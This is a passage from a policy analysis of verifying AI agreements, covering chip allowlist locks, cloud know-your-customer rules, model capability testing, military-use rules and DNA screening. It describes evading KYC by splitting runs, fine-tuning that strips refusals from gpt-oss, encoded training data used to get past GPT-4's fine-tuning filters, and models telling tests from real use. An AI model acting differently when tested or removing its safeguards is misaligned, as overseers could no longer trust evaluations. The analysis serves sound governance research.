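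The copy protection on Nintendo's Switch lasted only a year. In 2018 researchers published a flaw in the start-up code of the console's Nvidia processor. The factory writes that code permanently into the chip, so Nintendo could fix new consoles but not the ones it had sold. It could still bar altered consoles from its online services.

The copy protection on Microsoft's Xbox One worked much better. No public method for playing pirated games on the console appeared for more than ten years after its release in 2013. Microsoft had assumed that owners would attack the hardware itself, and it offered a developer mode in which hobbyists could run their own programs.

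Policy papers often cite Apple's iPhone, which runs only apps with an approved signature. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the US think tank CNAS, says that on-chip mechanisms ensure nobody can install unauthorised apps. That claim is too strong for older iPhones. Hackers repeatedly removed the restriction from early models, and in 2019 a researcher disclosed a permanent flaw in every model from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X. Public breaks of recent iPhones are rare.

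### Why some locks lasted longer

Six conditions explain most of these differences. The last column of the table applies them to a chip that runs only approved models.

| Condition | Ethereum limiter | Xbox One | AI chip with an allowlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the owner want to break the lock? | Miners did | Few had a strong reason | Depends on what the list excludes |
| Does one break serve everyone? | Yes, as a download | A software flaw could | A firmware flaw could |
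| Can the maker revoke old keys or software? | Only on new cards | Yes, when a console updates | Only if the chip has to update |
| Does the device need a server? | No | For updates and online play | Only if its licence expires |
| What does a bypass pay? | About $2.50 per card per day | The price of the games | Little for most owners |
| Does forbidden work resemble permitted work? | No | The console checks signatures instead | Yes, almost exactly |

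### Owners who want to break the lock

Most owners of AI chips would accept a list that contained the models they use. A bank that runs an approved copy of K3 gains nothing by breaking the lock. But if the list were so strict that the chips blocked every harmless fine-tune, thousands of researchers and hobbyists would have a reason to attack the lock, and some of them would be very good at it. If just one of them succeeded and published the method, the company with 16 H200s could run its altered copy of Inkling. Microsoft's developer mode suggests giving legitimate experimenters an easy way to get their work approved, but an AI authority would have to distinguish them from everyone else.

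The value of a bypass also depends on what the lock does. Smith estimated in March 2021 that an RTX 3060 at full speed earned about $5 a day, so removing the limiter was worth about $2.50 a day per card. An H200 that rents for $5.50 an hour brings in $132 a day. If an expired licence disabled the chip completely, as it might for a smuggler, a bypass would be worth about 50 times as much per chip as it was to a miner. For 10,000 smuggled chips, it would be worth $1.3 million a day, enough to pay for a serious laboratory.

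A chip with an allowlist can still run approved models, so a user who breaks the lock gains only the difference in value between the forbidden model and the best approved one. That difference may be close to nothing for an ordinary business. A criminal group might value an altered model highly, but it could also buy older chips or gaming cards that never had the lock. Miners had similar alternatives, because Nvidia never limited its top gaming card, the RTX 3090, or the cards it had already sold.

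### How far one break spreads

A cracked DVD player produced an unprotected copy of a film, which anyone could then watch on an unmodified player. Closed AI models whose weights are sent encrypted have the same weakness. If an attacker extracts a model's weights from one protected server, the protection on every other server no longer keeps those weights secret.

Console locks tolerate leaks better, because a console whose lock still works won't run a pirated game, however widely the game has spread online. Chips that refuse unapproved models would work the same way, so a locked chip could refuse K3 even though its weights are already public. Every group that wanted to run a forbidden model would need an unlocked chip of its own or access to somebody else's.

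How hard it is to unlock many chips depends on the type of break. If the flaw is in firmware that all the chips share, one person can publish a program for everyone else to download, as happened with the mining limiter. If each chip needs laboratory work, the method spreads slowly. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) says that some attacks on offline licensing might need expensive equipment and be difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The security blocks that Petrie proposes are also meant to make a break hard to repeat across many chips. These designs protect best against large projects, because a group that wants one copy of K3 has only a few chips to unlock.

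A lock that accepts any software signed by the manufacturer also fails when the manufacturer signs the wrong software, as Nvidia did with its accidental driver. Requiring several parties to sign each firmware release, as Petrie suggests for licences, would make such accidents less likely but would also slow urgent fixes.

### Repairing a broken lock

The first RTX 3060 cards could still run the faulty driver because they accepted any driver that Nvidia had signed. They lacked rollback protection, which stops a device from returning to older software. The export-control paper lists rollback protection as one of three features that offline licensing needs, and public documents suggest that the H100 has all three.

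Rollback protection works only after the owner installs the update. Game companies can usually count on owners to do so, because players want new games and online play. The studios had similar leverage with new films. But a company running K3 already has the weights, can disconnect its servers from the internet and may want nothing more from Nvidia for years.

An expiring licence would pressure owners to repair their chips. CNAS proposes a security module that blocks the chip unless its firmware is up to date and, where required, its licence is valid. If licences lasted a month and the authority renewed them only for repaired chips, a published flaw would in most cases be useful for a month at most. A flaw that let the owner skip the licence check would stay useful for longer, because the chip would then run without a renewal. As with the Switch, a flaw in permanent start-up code would remain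 in every chip already sold.

### Telling forbidden work from permitted work

Nvidia's limiter failed even though Ethereum mining was about as distinctive as a workload can be. It also targeted only one algorithm, so people could still mine many other currencies at full speed.

An AI chip could not recognise an altered copy of Inkling in this way, because the copy behaves just like the approved version. The lock would instead have to check the identity of the weights, as a console checks a game's signature, and this would raise all the difficulties of deciding which weights to approve.

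Behaviour is more useful for separating training from other work. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, using measurements such as power draw and network traffic. That result came from data centres where nobody was trying to evade detection. NBMiner partially bypassed Nvidia's limiter less than three months after the revised cards went on sale, which gives some idea of how quickly motivated users can adapt.

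### Inspectors and states

Data-centre chips have a large advantage over gaming cards and DVD players because inspectors can examine them. A miner who installed a bypass at home ran almost no risk, but under an AI agreement, a company whose chips showed signs of tampering could lose its licence, its customers or its hardware. CNAS therefore thinks tamper evidence, meaning marks of an attack that the owner can't erase, could be enough where inspectors visit occasionally. Ansari also argues that the standard against states should be that tampering is detectable, and compares this to the International Atomic Energy Agency's approach.

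Sealing an AI chip is difficult. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that coolant and very fast data connections have to pass through any tamper-proof enclosure. A seal also shows only whether someone has opened the box. A software bypass leaves the seal intact, so inspectors would have to check the firmware too. Neither seals nor firmware checks help with 16 chips in an office that no inspector visits, and the comparison with consoles fully applies there.

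A state can do far more than the hobbyists who attacked consoles. Ansari divides attackers into three groups. Commercial firms that want to avoid fees or reports would mostly look for software flaws. Well-funded groups outside government could also physically attack selected chips with commercially available equipment. States have laboratories that can take a chip apart and edit its circuits, but this doesn't scale to thousands of chips. Ansari therefore worries more about a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, because every chip in the production run would contain it.

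The iPhone shows how much more states can do than hobbyists. Public breaks of recent iPhones are rare, yet governments have bought spyware that takes over fully updated phones. Governments also keep their methods secret. NiceHash advertised its bypass, so Nvidia knew what had failed. A state that had broken the lock on AI chips would say nothing, and the manufacturer would have no reason to issue a fix.

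### How much delay a lock can buy

First attempts to lock hardware tend to fail. Hackers broke both of Microsoft's earlier consoles, and the company learned from those attacks when it designed the Xbox One. Nobody has yet had a comparable reason to attack restrictions on AI chips. CNAS recommends a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's chips. Manufacturers could then learn some of the same lessons before a treaty depends on those features.

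Even a broken lock deters most people. Nintendo sold more than a billion Switch games despite the flaw in its early consoles, because most owners never tried to exploit it. That is good enough for a company that sells games. It would also be good enough for an agreement meant to slow down a large industry, since a frontier developer needs many thousands of chips and could hardly hide that it had unlocked them. But it wouldn't keep every terrorist group away from a particular model, because such a group would be among the few owners who tried to break the lock.

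A lock can also succeed by outlasting the need for it, as Nvidia's nearly did. The need for a lock on AI chips doesn't fade in the same way. If models that fit on a gaming card still trail the best by 6 to 12 months, a perfect lock on data-centre chips would delay private users' access to a given level of ability by about a year at most. A longer delay would require locking gaming cards too, and their owners have already broken one Nvidia lock.

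## Identity checks on cloud customers

Someone who doesn't own 16 H200s can rent them from a cloud provider, a company that lets customers use its computers over the internet. Governments could impose a know-your-customer (KYC) duty, which would require the provider to find out who its customers are, as banks already must. Some versions would also make the provider report certain uses or refuse service. Most proposals concern customers who train very large models, so they would do little about someone who fine-tunes or runs an open model.

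### Lessons from banking

US banks have to check a new customer's identity, find out who really owns a corporate customer, look harder at risky customers and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose applying many of these rules to companies that sell AI computing. They see an advantage over export controls on chips, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, while a government can't recall a chip after export.

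The banks' history also contains two warnings. Regulators didn't enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Because banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers split large sums into smaller ones to avoid being reported, a practice called structuring that is now a crime in itself.

### What a cloud provider can see

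For *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues interviewed six providers and read the privacy policies of several large and small ones. The table summarises their findings.

| Information | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, internet address | Yes | Often |
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
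| Power use and network traffic | Yes, for maintenance | Yes, but the job would probably run more slowly |
| How hard each chip and its memory are working | Some do | Yes, but the job would probably run more slowly |
| Code, data and training settings | No | Providers don't normally look |

Billing records are enough to calculate the most computing a customer could have done:

maximum FLOP = number of chips × top speed of each chip × rental time

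The result doesn't show what the customer did with the chips. To find out, a provider could try workload classification, which means inferring the type of job from signals such as power use and network traffic. Heim and colleagues think this would probably work for large training runs and large-scale inference. They suggest that customers declare what they are doing, so the provider can compare the declaration with the signals and ask about any mismatch.

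Heim and colleagues warn that even the 95 per cent accuracy of the classifiers mentioned earlier may be too low if a false alarm means reporting a customer to a regulator. At a 5 per cent error rate, a provider that checked 100,000 innocent jobs would wrongly flag about 5,000.

Small jobs are harder to classify if the customer hides them. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, the basic classifier caught only 30 to 74 per cent of LoRA fine-tuning that the researchers had mixed with other work. Adding a rule that detects a characteristic dip in the signal raised this to at least 90 per cent. But even a perfect classifier would not show whether a customer was fine-tuning for a harmful purpose.

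### Identifying, reporting and refusing

A law can require a provider to identify its customers without requiring it to report or refuse any of them. The main proposals combine these duties differently.

Egan and Heim propose full identity checks for customers who use more than about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4. Each customer above that threshold would have to supply proof of incorporation, the names of its directors, and details of anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. It would also have to explain in general terms what the computing was for. The provider would get warnings when a customer reached 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, and would cut off anyone who crossed it without having been checked.

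Providers would report customers who matched a government list of warning signs, such as unclear funding. Egan and Heim also want the government to bar providers from selling this much computing without a licence to organisations on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist.

Heim and colleagues would have providers not only keep records but also check that customers' declarations were true. A provider could refuse to run a large training job until the developer proved that it had notified the government. The proposal would cover American developers as well as foreign ones. Both papers concentrate on the largest developers. Egan and Heim leave out inference, and Heim and colleagues leave out services that offer ready-made models.

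The US Commerce Department proposed a rule on January 29, 2024, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). The rule would have required US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, whatever the size of the job. They would also have had to report foreign customers who used their services to train large AI models, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024).

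The proposed rule would have required a report on the training of a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The department would have set the technical criteria later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. The 2023 executive order behind this part of the rule used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

The department could also have restricted or banned service to some foreign customers. Heim and colleagues point out that this power depended on a record of malicious cyber activity. The government could not have used it to stop a foreign customer from training a model merely because someone might misuse the model later.

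### Where the law stands

The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 order, but this removed only part of the rule's legal basis. The rule also rested on a 2021 order about cyber attacks, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*.

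US providers still seem to have had no general duty to report in June 2026. A bill from that month, the Cloud Security Act, would let them voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)). There would be little need for this if the 2024 rule were in force.

The House of Representatives passed a stronger bill on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. US export controls cover the sale of a chip to a foreign customer but not the rental of the same chip over the internet. US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department control remote access too, where it finds a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill doesn't require KYC checks or set a compute threshold. But the department could require a licence for certain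 foreign customers, and providers would then have to identify their customers to comply.

The bill was still with the Senate Banking Committee in August 2026 (PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*). It doesn't appear to be among the three export-control bills that congressional leaders have agreed to attach to the annual defence bill. Those are the AI Overwatch, Match and Chip Security Acts, according to coverage including Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

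The EU's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on their developers, not on the companies that rent them chips. Under guidelines from 2025, someone who modifies another company's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Inkling, that threshold is about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The fine-tuning job with 10,000 examples uses 500,000 times less compute than the threshold.

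The UK had no comparable know-your-customer duty for cloud providers in 2025. Egan and Heim expected the UK to be especially sensitive to the burden on business. China requires real-name registration for many online services, and its cloud companies verify identities when customers open accounts. These checks identify the customer but don't show which model the customer runs.

### Three customers

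The table compares three customers of US companies. A large developer rents 5,000 H200s for six months, another customer rents 16 H200s for a week, and a third person sends 10,000 examples to a hosted service such as Tinker to fine-tune Inkling. The table assumes the earlier price of $5.50 an hour for an H200.

| | Large developer | Short-term renter | Fine-tuning customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $120 million | About $15,000 | Perhaps $140 |
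| Compute | At most 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | At most 9.7 × 10²¹ FLOP | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |
| Compared with Egan and Heim's threshold | Up to 3.9 times as much | At most 1/2,000 | 1/2,700,000 |
| Does the provider handle readable data? | Not normally | Not normally | Yes |

Egan and Heim's scheme would cover the large developer. A contract of this size usually involves the provider's sales staff, so the provider already knows a lot about the customer. But a reporting rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would miss even this developer, who couldn't reach that total by running every chip at full speed for the whole six months.

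The short-term renter is far below either threshold. In a week, 16 H200s running K3 could produce about 89 million tokens, which by the earlier estimate is more than enough to turn a published Firefox security fix into a working attack. The renter could also remove Inkling's safeguards in less than an hour. The 2024 rule would have required the provider to identify a foreign renter, but not to report the job. If the renter was American, the provider would not have had to do either.

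The hosted service has access to much more than a cloud provider does, because it must process the training examples and requests itself. Unless it uses confidential computing to block its own access, it can read the examples, the finished adapter and every later request. It could screen the examples before training, test the adapted model afterwards and refuse to run it. Asking Inkling 1,000 harmful questions and generating 1,000 tokens for each answer would cost about $5 at Tinker's listed price. This is only a basic test, but it might catch a customer who had crudely removed the safeguards.

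Screening the fine-tuning data is less reliable. A customer can teach the model a secret code and then write the harmful examples in it, so no single example looks suspicious. Researchers did this to GPT-4 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service in 2024. A provider could still look for unusual data, but it would have to expect customers to adapt.

The 2024 rule probably wouldn't have covered such a service. According to Morrison Foerster, its definition included managed services only if the customer could run software "that is not predefined". A customer who only uploads examples to the provider's training program arguably doesn't do that, but one who controls the training in more detail might. Even if the rule covered the service, the job would be much too small to trigger a report. The Remote Access Security Act might apply to a foreign customer, since the training runs on the service's chips,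 but only if the Commerce Department wrote a rule for it.

A hosted service that rents its chips creates another gap. The cloud provider checks the identity of the service, which is a well-known company, but has no direct contact with the thousands of people who use it. A KYC duty would need to apply to the service as well.

Heim and colleagues note that laws already require cloud companies to act on child sexual abuse material. A similar law could require fine-tuning services to report customers who train models to help with biological weapons, however small the job. It would be harder to apply, because investigators can usually recognise an illegal image, but biology training data may be as useful to a vaccine researcher as to someone developing a weapon.

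Such a duty would be most useful for closed models, which customers can fine-tune only through the developer or its partners. A customer whom Tinker refused could still fine-tune an open model on eight rented H200s. A service that lets customers download their adapters also can't control how they use them. The checks would still stop people who lack the skill to set up their own server, who may be a large share of those who would try.

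### Ways around the checks

*The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for training thresholds to work. Training advanced models must require large, monitored clusters, and models that people can train below the threshold must not be dangerous. Even if both conditions hold, a training threshold does nothing about open models already released.

A developer who does need a large run can try structuring, which means splitting the run to stay below a warning level. If the developer divided a run of 10²⁶ FLOP equally among 11 providers, each would handle about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below Egan and Heim's first warning level. The developer could also use one provider after another, so Heim and colleagues recommend tracking how fast a customer computes as well as the total.

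Training methods that need little communication make it easier to split a training run across providers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet on computers that exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Developers could spread each exchange over a longer period to hide the pattern. Providers might notice which outside addresses a customer's chips communicate with, but the paper says this would probably be difficult unless providers share information. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites Seferis and Fist, who are more hopeful and think splitting is detectable if each provider can classify the jobs on its machines.

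US competition law may limit what rival providers can tell one another, so Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. The method detects a shared customer only if that customer uses the same identity with both companies. Someone with several shell companies would look like several customers, so Egan and Heim want providers to record the real owners. Scher and Thiergart advise verifiers to assume that all of a cloud's customers could be working for one actor.

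Splitting a job across providers to stay below a threshold is at least inconvenient for a large developer. Each of the 11 providers would have to supply nearly 9,000 H100s for a month, and a customer of that size attracts attention. A short-term renter doesn't need to split the job, because the whole job is already below every threshold.

Resellers put another company between the provider and the user. The 2024 rule covered foreign resellers of US services, and Egan and Heim propose that providers investigate anyone who sublets chips from a large customer. On a GPU marketplace, many owners rent out their machines through one website. The website could check identities, but it may not control the machines or be able to measure what they do. Small owners, such as someone renting out eight cards, are also unlikely to have a compliance department.

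The renter could also go to a country with weaker rules, which is why Heim and colleagues say their scheme's success depends on many countries adopting it. Few places can host a run on 30,000 chips, and the United States can put pressure on most of them through its chip exports. But a customer who wants 16 chips needs to find only one provider, in any country, that doesn't check who its customers are.

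People who own their hardware have no cloud provider to check them. Egan and Heim suggest extending the scheme to chip sellers and to companies that use their own computers, but only above the threshold, which would exclude a company with 16 H200s or anyone with a gaming card. A KYC duty is also weak against a government that controls its own cloud companies, so checking such a government would require the direct data-centre checks described earlier. This may be why only two of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include KYC for compute providers.

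### Privacy, small firms and lighter checks

Financial companies in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in 2022, according to figures that Egan and Heim cite. They expect a cloud scheme to cost far less, because only a handful of models had reached their threshold in 2023. For a developer that spends $50 million on a training run, the cost of filling in the forms would be small.

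That reply no longer holds if the threshold falls far enough to include the short-term renter. Sixteen chips can do as much computing in a week as one chip does in 16 weeks, so the full checks would also apply to any student or start-up that rented a single H200 for 16 weeks. Small providers would have to check all of these customers, and they have far fewer customers than Amazon or Microsoft over which to spread the cost.

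Privacy is also easier to protect when the customers being checked are large. Heim and colleagues point out that data protection law mainly protects individuals and puts fewer limits on information about companies. But many small customers are individuals. A US government advisory committee criticized even the 2024 rule's plan to identify all foreign customers, which it thought would do little against cyber attacks, harm privacy and make American providers less competitive.

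Egan and Heim propose two levels of checks. Every cloud customer would go through a light identity check, and only those near the threshold would be asked about their owners, funding and plans. Heim and colleagues would also let providers keep most records themselves and hand them over only when the law requires it, for example under a warrant.

With a light check, the provider still wouldn't know that the short-term renter was removing Inkling's safeguards. The check would help mainly after an attack. If investigators traced the attack to a rented server, they could ask who had paid for it, and knowing this would deter some people. A criminal group could use a stolen identity, but it would take an extra risk each time it opened an account.

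## Restricting uses and capabilities instead of compute

Since identity checks don't show what a customer does with a model, an agreement could restrict harm more directly. It could ban the release of models with certain abilities, ban certain uses of AI, or control a physical step that a harmful use requires, such as buying synthetic DNA. None of these rules depends on how much compute someone uses, but each requires different evidence to verify.

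| What the rule restricts | Example | Evidence of a violation | Who could gather it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | Nobody may release a model that helps novices make a biological weapon | The model passes agreed tests | Developers, government institutes and outside testers |
| What people use AI for | Armed forces may not attack without a human decision | Logs, witnesses or the attack itself | Operators, intelligence agencies and investigators |
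| A physical step | Suppliers may not ship dangerous DNA without checks | A supplier fills a test order | Suppliers, and inspectors posing as customers |

### Trusting another country's test results

Suppose two governments agree not to deploy any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Each would need to trust the other's test results. Scher and Thiergart name three difficulties: making sure the test covers the right model, keeping both sides' secrets, and making sure the test is effective. A certified evaluation could use a trusted execution environment to deal with authenticity and secrecy:

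1. Both sides approve the test program, and the chip will run nothing else.
2. The developer loads the model. The tester can't see the weights, and the developer can't see the questions.
3. The chip signs the score together with a hash of the weights.
4. When the model goes into service, the chips that run it sign the same hash, which shows that it is the model the tester examined.

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of this to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. They also thought the science of evaluation was immature, and testing has since become harder. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note that frontier models are increasingly able to tell tests from real use, so a model that scores well may behave differently later.

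Companies already let outsiders test their models, but without the cryptography. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, had access to GPT-6.2 Astra for three weeks before its release, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. Under a treaty, the other side would want proof that customers got the updated version, and the matching hash would provide it.

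A certificate covers only the models that a developer submits. Baker and colleagues rely on their six layers of verification to catch a developer who hides one. Three layers are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. Baker and colleagues think that states could probably get around the technical layers until engineers solve a long list of problems, but that whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation.

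These layers could show that a large company had skipped a required test. They would not cover the company with 16 H200s and its altered copy of Inkling, because Baker and colleagues deliberately exclude activity on that scale.

Open-weight models are much easier to test, since any government can download the weights without asking the developer. A ban on releasing models above a certain level of ability would therefore be fairly easy to verify, because anyone can see a public release, but nobody can recall the copies after one. Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners for testing, then to other customers, and finally as open weights. Epoch AI found that the publicly released model can still turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks. An agreement would need a common limit that doesn't depend on each developer's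 judgement.

### Why a test result can expire

A test of a model's released version can badly understate what the model can do after someone modifies it. OpenAI studied this before releasing gpt-oss, its 2025 open-weight model. The release version scored zero on one set of written biology questions because it refused to answer, but after further training the model scored above human experts.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could adapt gpt-oss but not train such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its other abilities. They then used reinforcement learning to make it as capable as they could in biology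 and cybersecurity, giving it a web browser for the biology tasks and a terminal for the cybersecurity tasks.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers judged even the altered model to be below "High" capability, the level at which a model would give novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats. In biology, the altered model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's tests and did worse on the rest. It also did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In cybersecurity, it did worse than o3.

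OpenAI had a stake in the result, but it also had a better training system than most attackers. On most of the biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the other models the same malicious training, so if anything the comparison overstates what gpt-oss added.

At $4 an hour for an H100, the attacker's assumed budget of a million dollars would pay for about 350 of them for a month. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to have trouble recognising a hidden site with 1,000 H100s, so an attacker could repeat this kind of training without being conspicuous.

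OpenAI's answer also dates from 2025, and somebody who adapts gpt-oss now can use better training methods and training examples written by newer models. Better tools or a larger token budget for each attempt can also raise a model's abilities without changing its weights. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI found that no model could complete it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at ten million would have recorded a failure and might have called the model safe. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rates on other cyber tasks also rose with the token budget.

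An evaluation can also miss a capability if it includes too few attempts. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10 per cent, an evaluator who ran only five attempts would have a 59 per cent chance of seeing no success.

Tse and colleagues recommend that developers repeat the affected tests after any material change in training, tools or how they release the model. They also consider worst-case tests with malicious fine-tuning necessary before an open release. But after an open release, people other than the developer make the changes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many users will probably lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that a few highly motivated users are a greater concern. A few may be enough to defeat the safeguards, because they can publish the altered version.

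Developers could try to make a result last longer by removing dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Tse and colleagues count this among the most durable defences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested it on models that learn patterns in proteins much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Models trained without viral proteins were clearly worse at predicting them than models trained with them, but filtering hardly affected predictions of other proteins.

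They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing data. The largest model, with three billion parameters, regained the lost performance with at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about $80 of H100 time. By the usual approximation, that is 0.4 per cent of the pre-training compute. An attacker would need the right data, and the cost rose with the size of the model. Still, Maiwald and colleagues calculate that undoing similar filtering in a 6.9-billion-parameter language model would also cost less than $100. The threat model in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reasonably includes people who fine-tune a released model on public biological data.

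If results go out of date this easily, an agreement needs a safety margin. Tse and colleagues suggest that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one. This would restrict some models that turn out to be harmless. The margin would also be hard to set, because nobody knows how much future tools will add to a model's abilities.

### Rules on use, and the US-China understanding on military AI

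Verifying a rule on use requires evidence of what people did with a model. In a declared data centre, replay and attestation could show which model ran and which requests it processed. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. States would have to install special verification hardware in data centres and build a shared data centre that both sides trust, where checks could run without revealing secrets.

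This conclusion rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. For example, Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to train across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that the rules may have to cover.

They are much less hopeful about rules on AI in weapons, whose verifiability they rate as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of effort. Inspectors can attach equipment to a data centre because it stays in one place, but a drone moves, carries its own processor and may contain some of a country's most closely guarded software. A rival who inspected that software might learn how to defeat the weapon, and the owner could install a different version as soon as the inspectors left.

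Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reportedly reached an understanding in Shenzhen in November 2026 that restricts how AI is used rather than compute. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

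Even the scope is unclear. Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at others only of "major" actions or operations. Choosing a target for one drone is a military decision but probably not a major operation. Bessent also used the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, "SI" (for "super intelligence"), so a government could argue that a missile's image-recognition program doesn't count as SI.

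Suppose the rule requires an officer to approve every strike. Observers can't tell from watching a strike whether an officer approved it. The drone's owner may have a log of the approval, but the owner could forge one. Even a genuine log might show only that an officer pressed a button every few seconds, not that the officer considered each strike. Engineers who examined a captured drone might establish that it could fire without permission, but not that it had done so. The best evidence would probably come from intelligence agencies and defectors. Counting AI chips wouldn't help, because the program that recognises targets can run on a small processor inside the weapon.

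A rule that covers only major operations is easier to keep. Launching a major operation involves many people, some of whom might reveal a violation, and neither leader has much reason to let a program start a war. The understanding could therefore influence behaviour without verification. It would be weakest in a long war fought with drones, where waiting for a human decision could mean losing the drone.

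### What the chemical and biological weapons treaties show

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also restricts purposes. It bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon but allows the same chemical for peaceful work, such as treating water with chlorine. Inspectors can't see intentions, so the treaty also sets production thresholds that they can check. A country must declare a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, an industrial chemical that armies used as a weapon in the First World War, and inspectors may visit if the plant makes more than 200 tonnes. The limits are far lower for nerve agents such as sarin, but a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine is exempt from declaration and inspection.

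By 2023 the member states of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, with inspectors checking the work. Syria was a member, but investigators concluded that its air force had gone on using chemical weapons. The treaty has worked well for large declared stocks and factories, and less well for hidden ones.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological agents that have no peaceful justification, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly expanded a weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people. Other governments learned the programme's true size largely from defectors, the first of whom left in 1989. Countries then spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would miss cheaters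 and expose military and commercial secrets.

Biology is harder to inspect partly because a laboratory can grow a large stock from one vial, so inspectors who count litres or grams may learn nothing important. Model weights are just as easy to copy. Large data centres are more like chemical plants, with equipment that inspectors can count and owners who expect to deal with regulators. An AI treaty modelled on the chemical convention could require those data centres to be declared and inspected, but 16 chips in an office would probably fall under an exemption like the convention's for 100 grams.

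The Soviet case also supports Baker and colleagues' emphasis on people. A programme with tens of thousands of staff stayed largely hidden for well over a decade, although any one of them could have exposed it. If a treaty on AI use relied on whistleblowers alone, violations might stay hidden just as long.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

An AI model can suggest a dangerous virus, but somebody has to make it in a laboratory. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* describes a threat model in which attackers use an AI model to generate viral sequences, enhance hazardous traits and rank the results by predicted virulence. To test or use any of these designs, the attackers would need the physical genetic material, and most laboratories order synthetic DNA from a specialist company.

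The company can check each order:

1. It confirms who the customer is.
2. Software compares the ordered sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins.
3. If there is a match, a specialist asks what the customer wants it for, and refuses the order if the answer is unconvincing.
4. The company keeps a record in case investigators need it.

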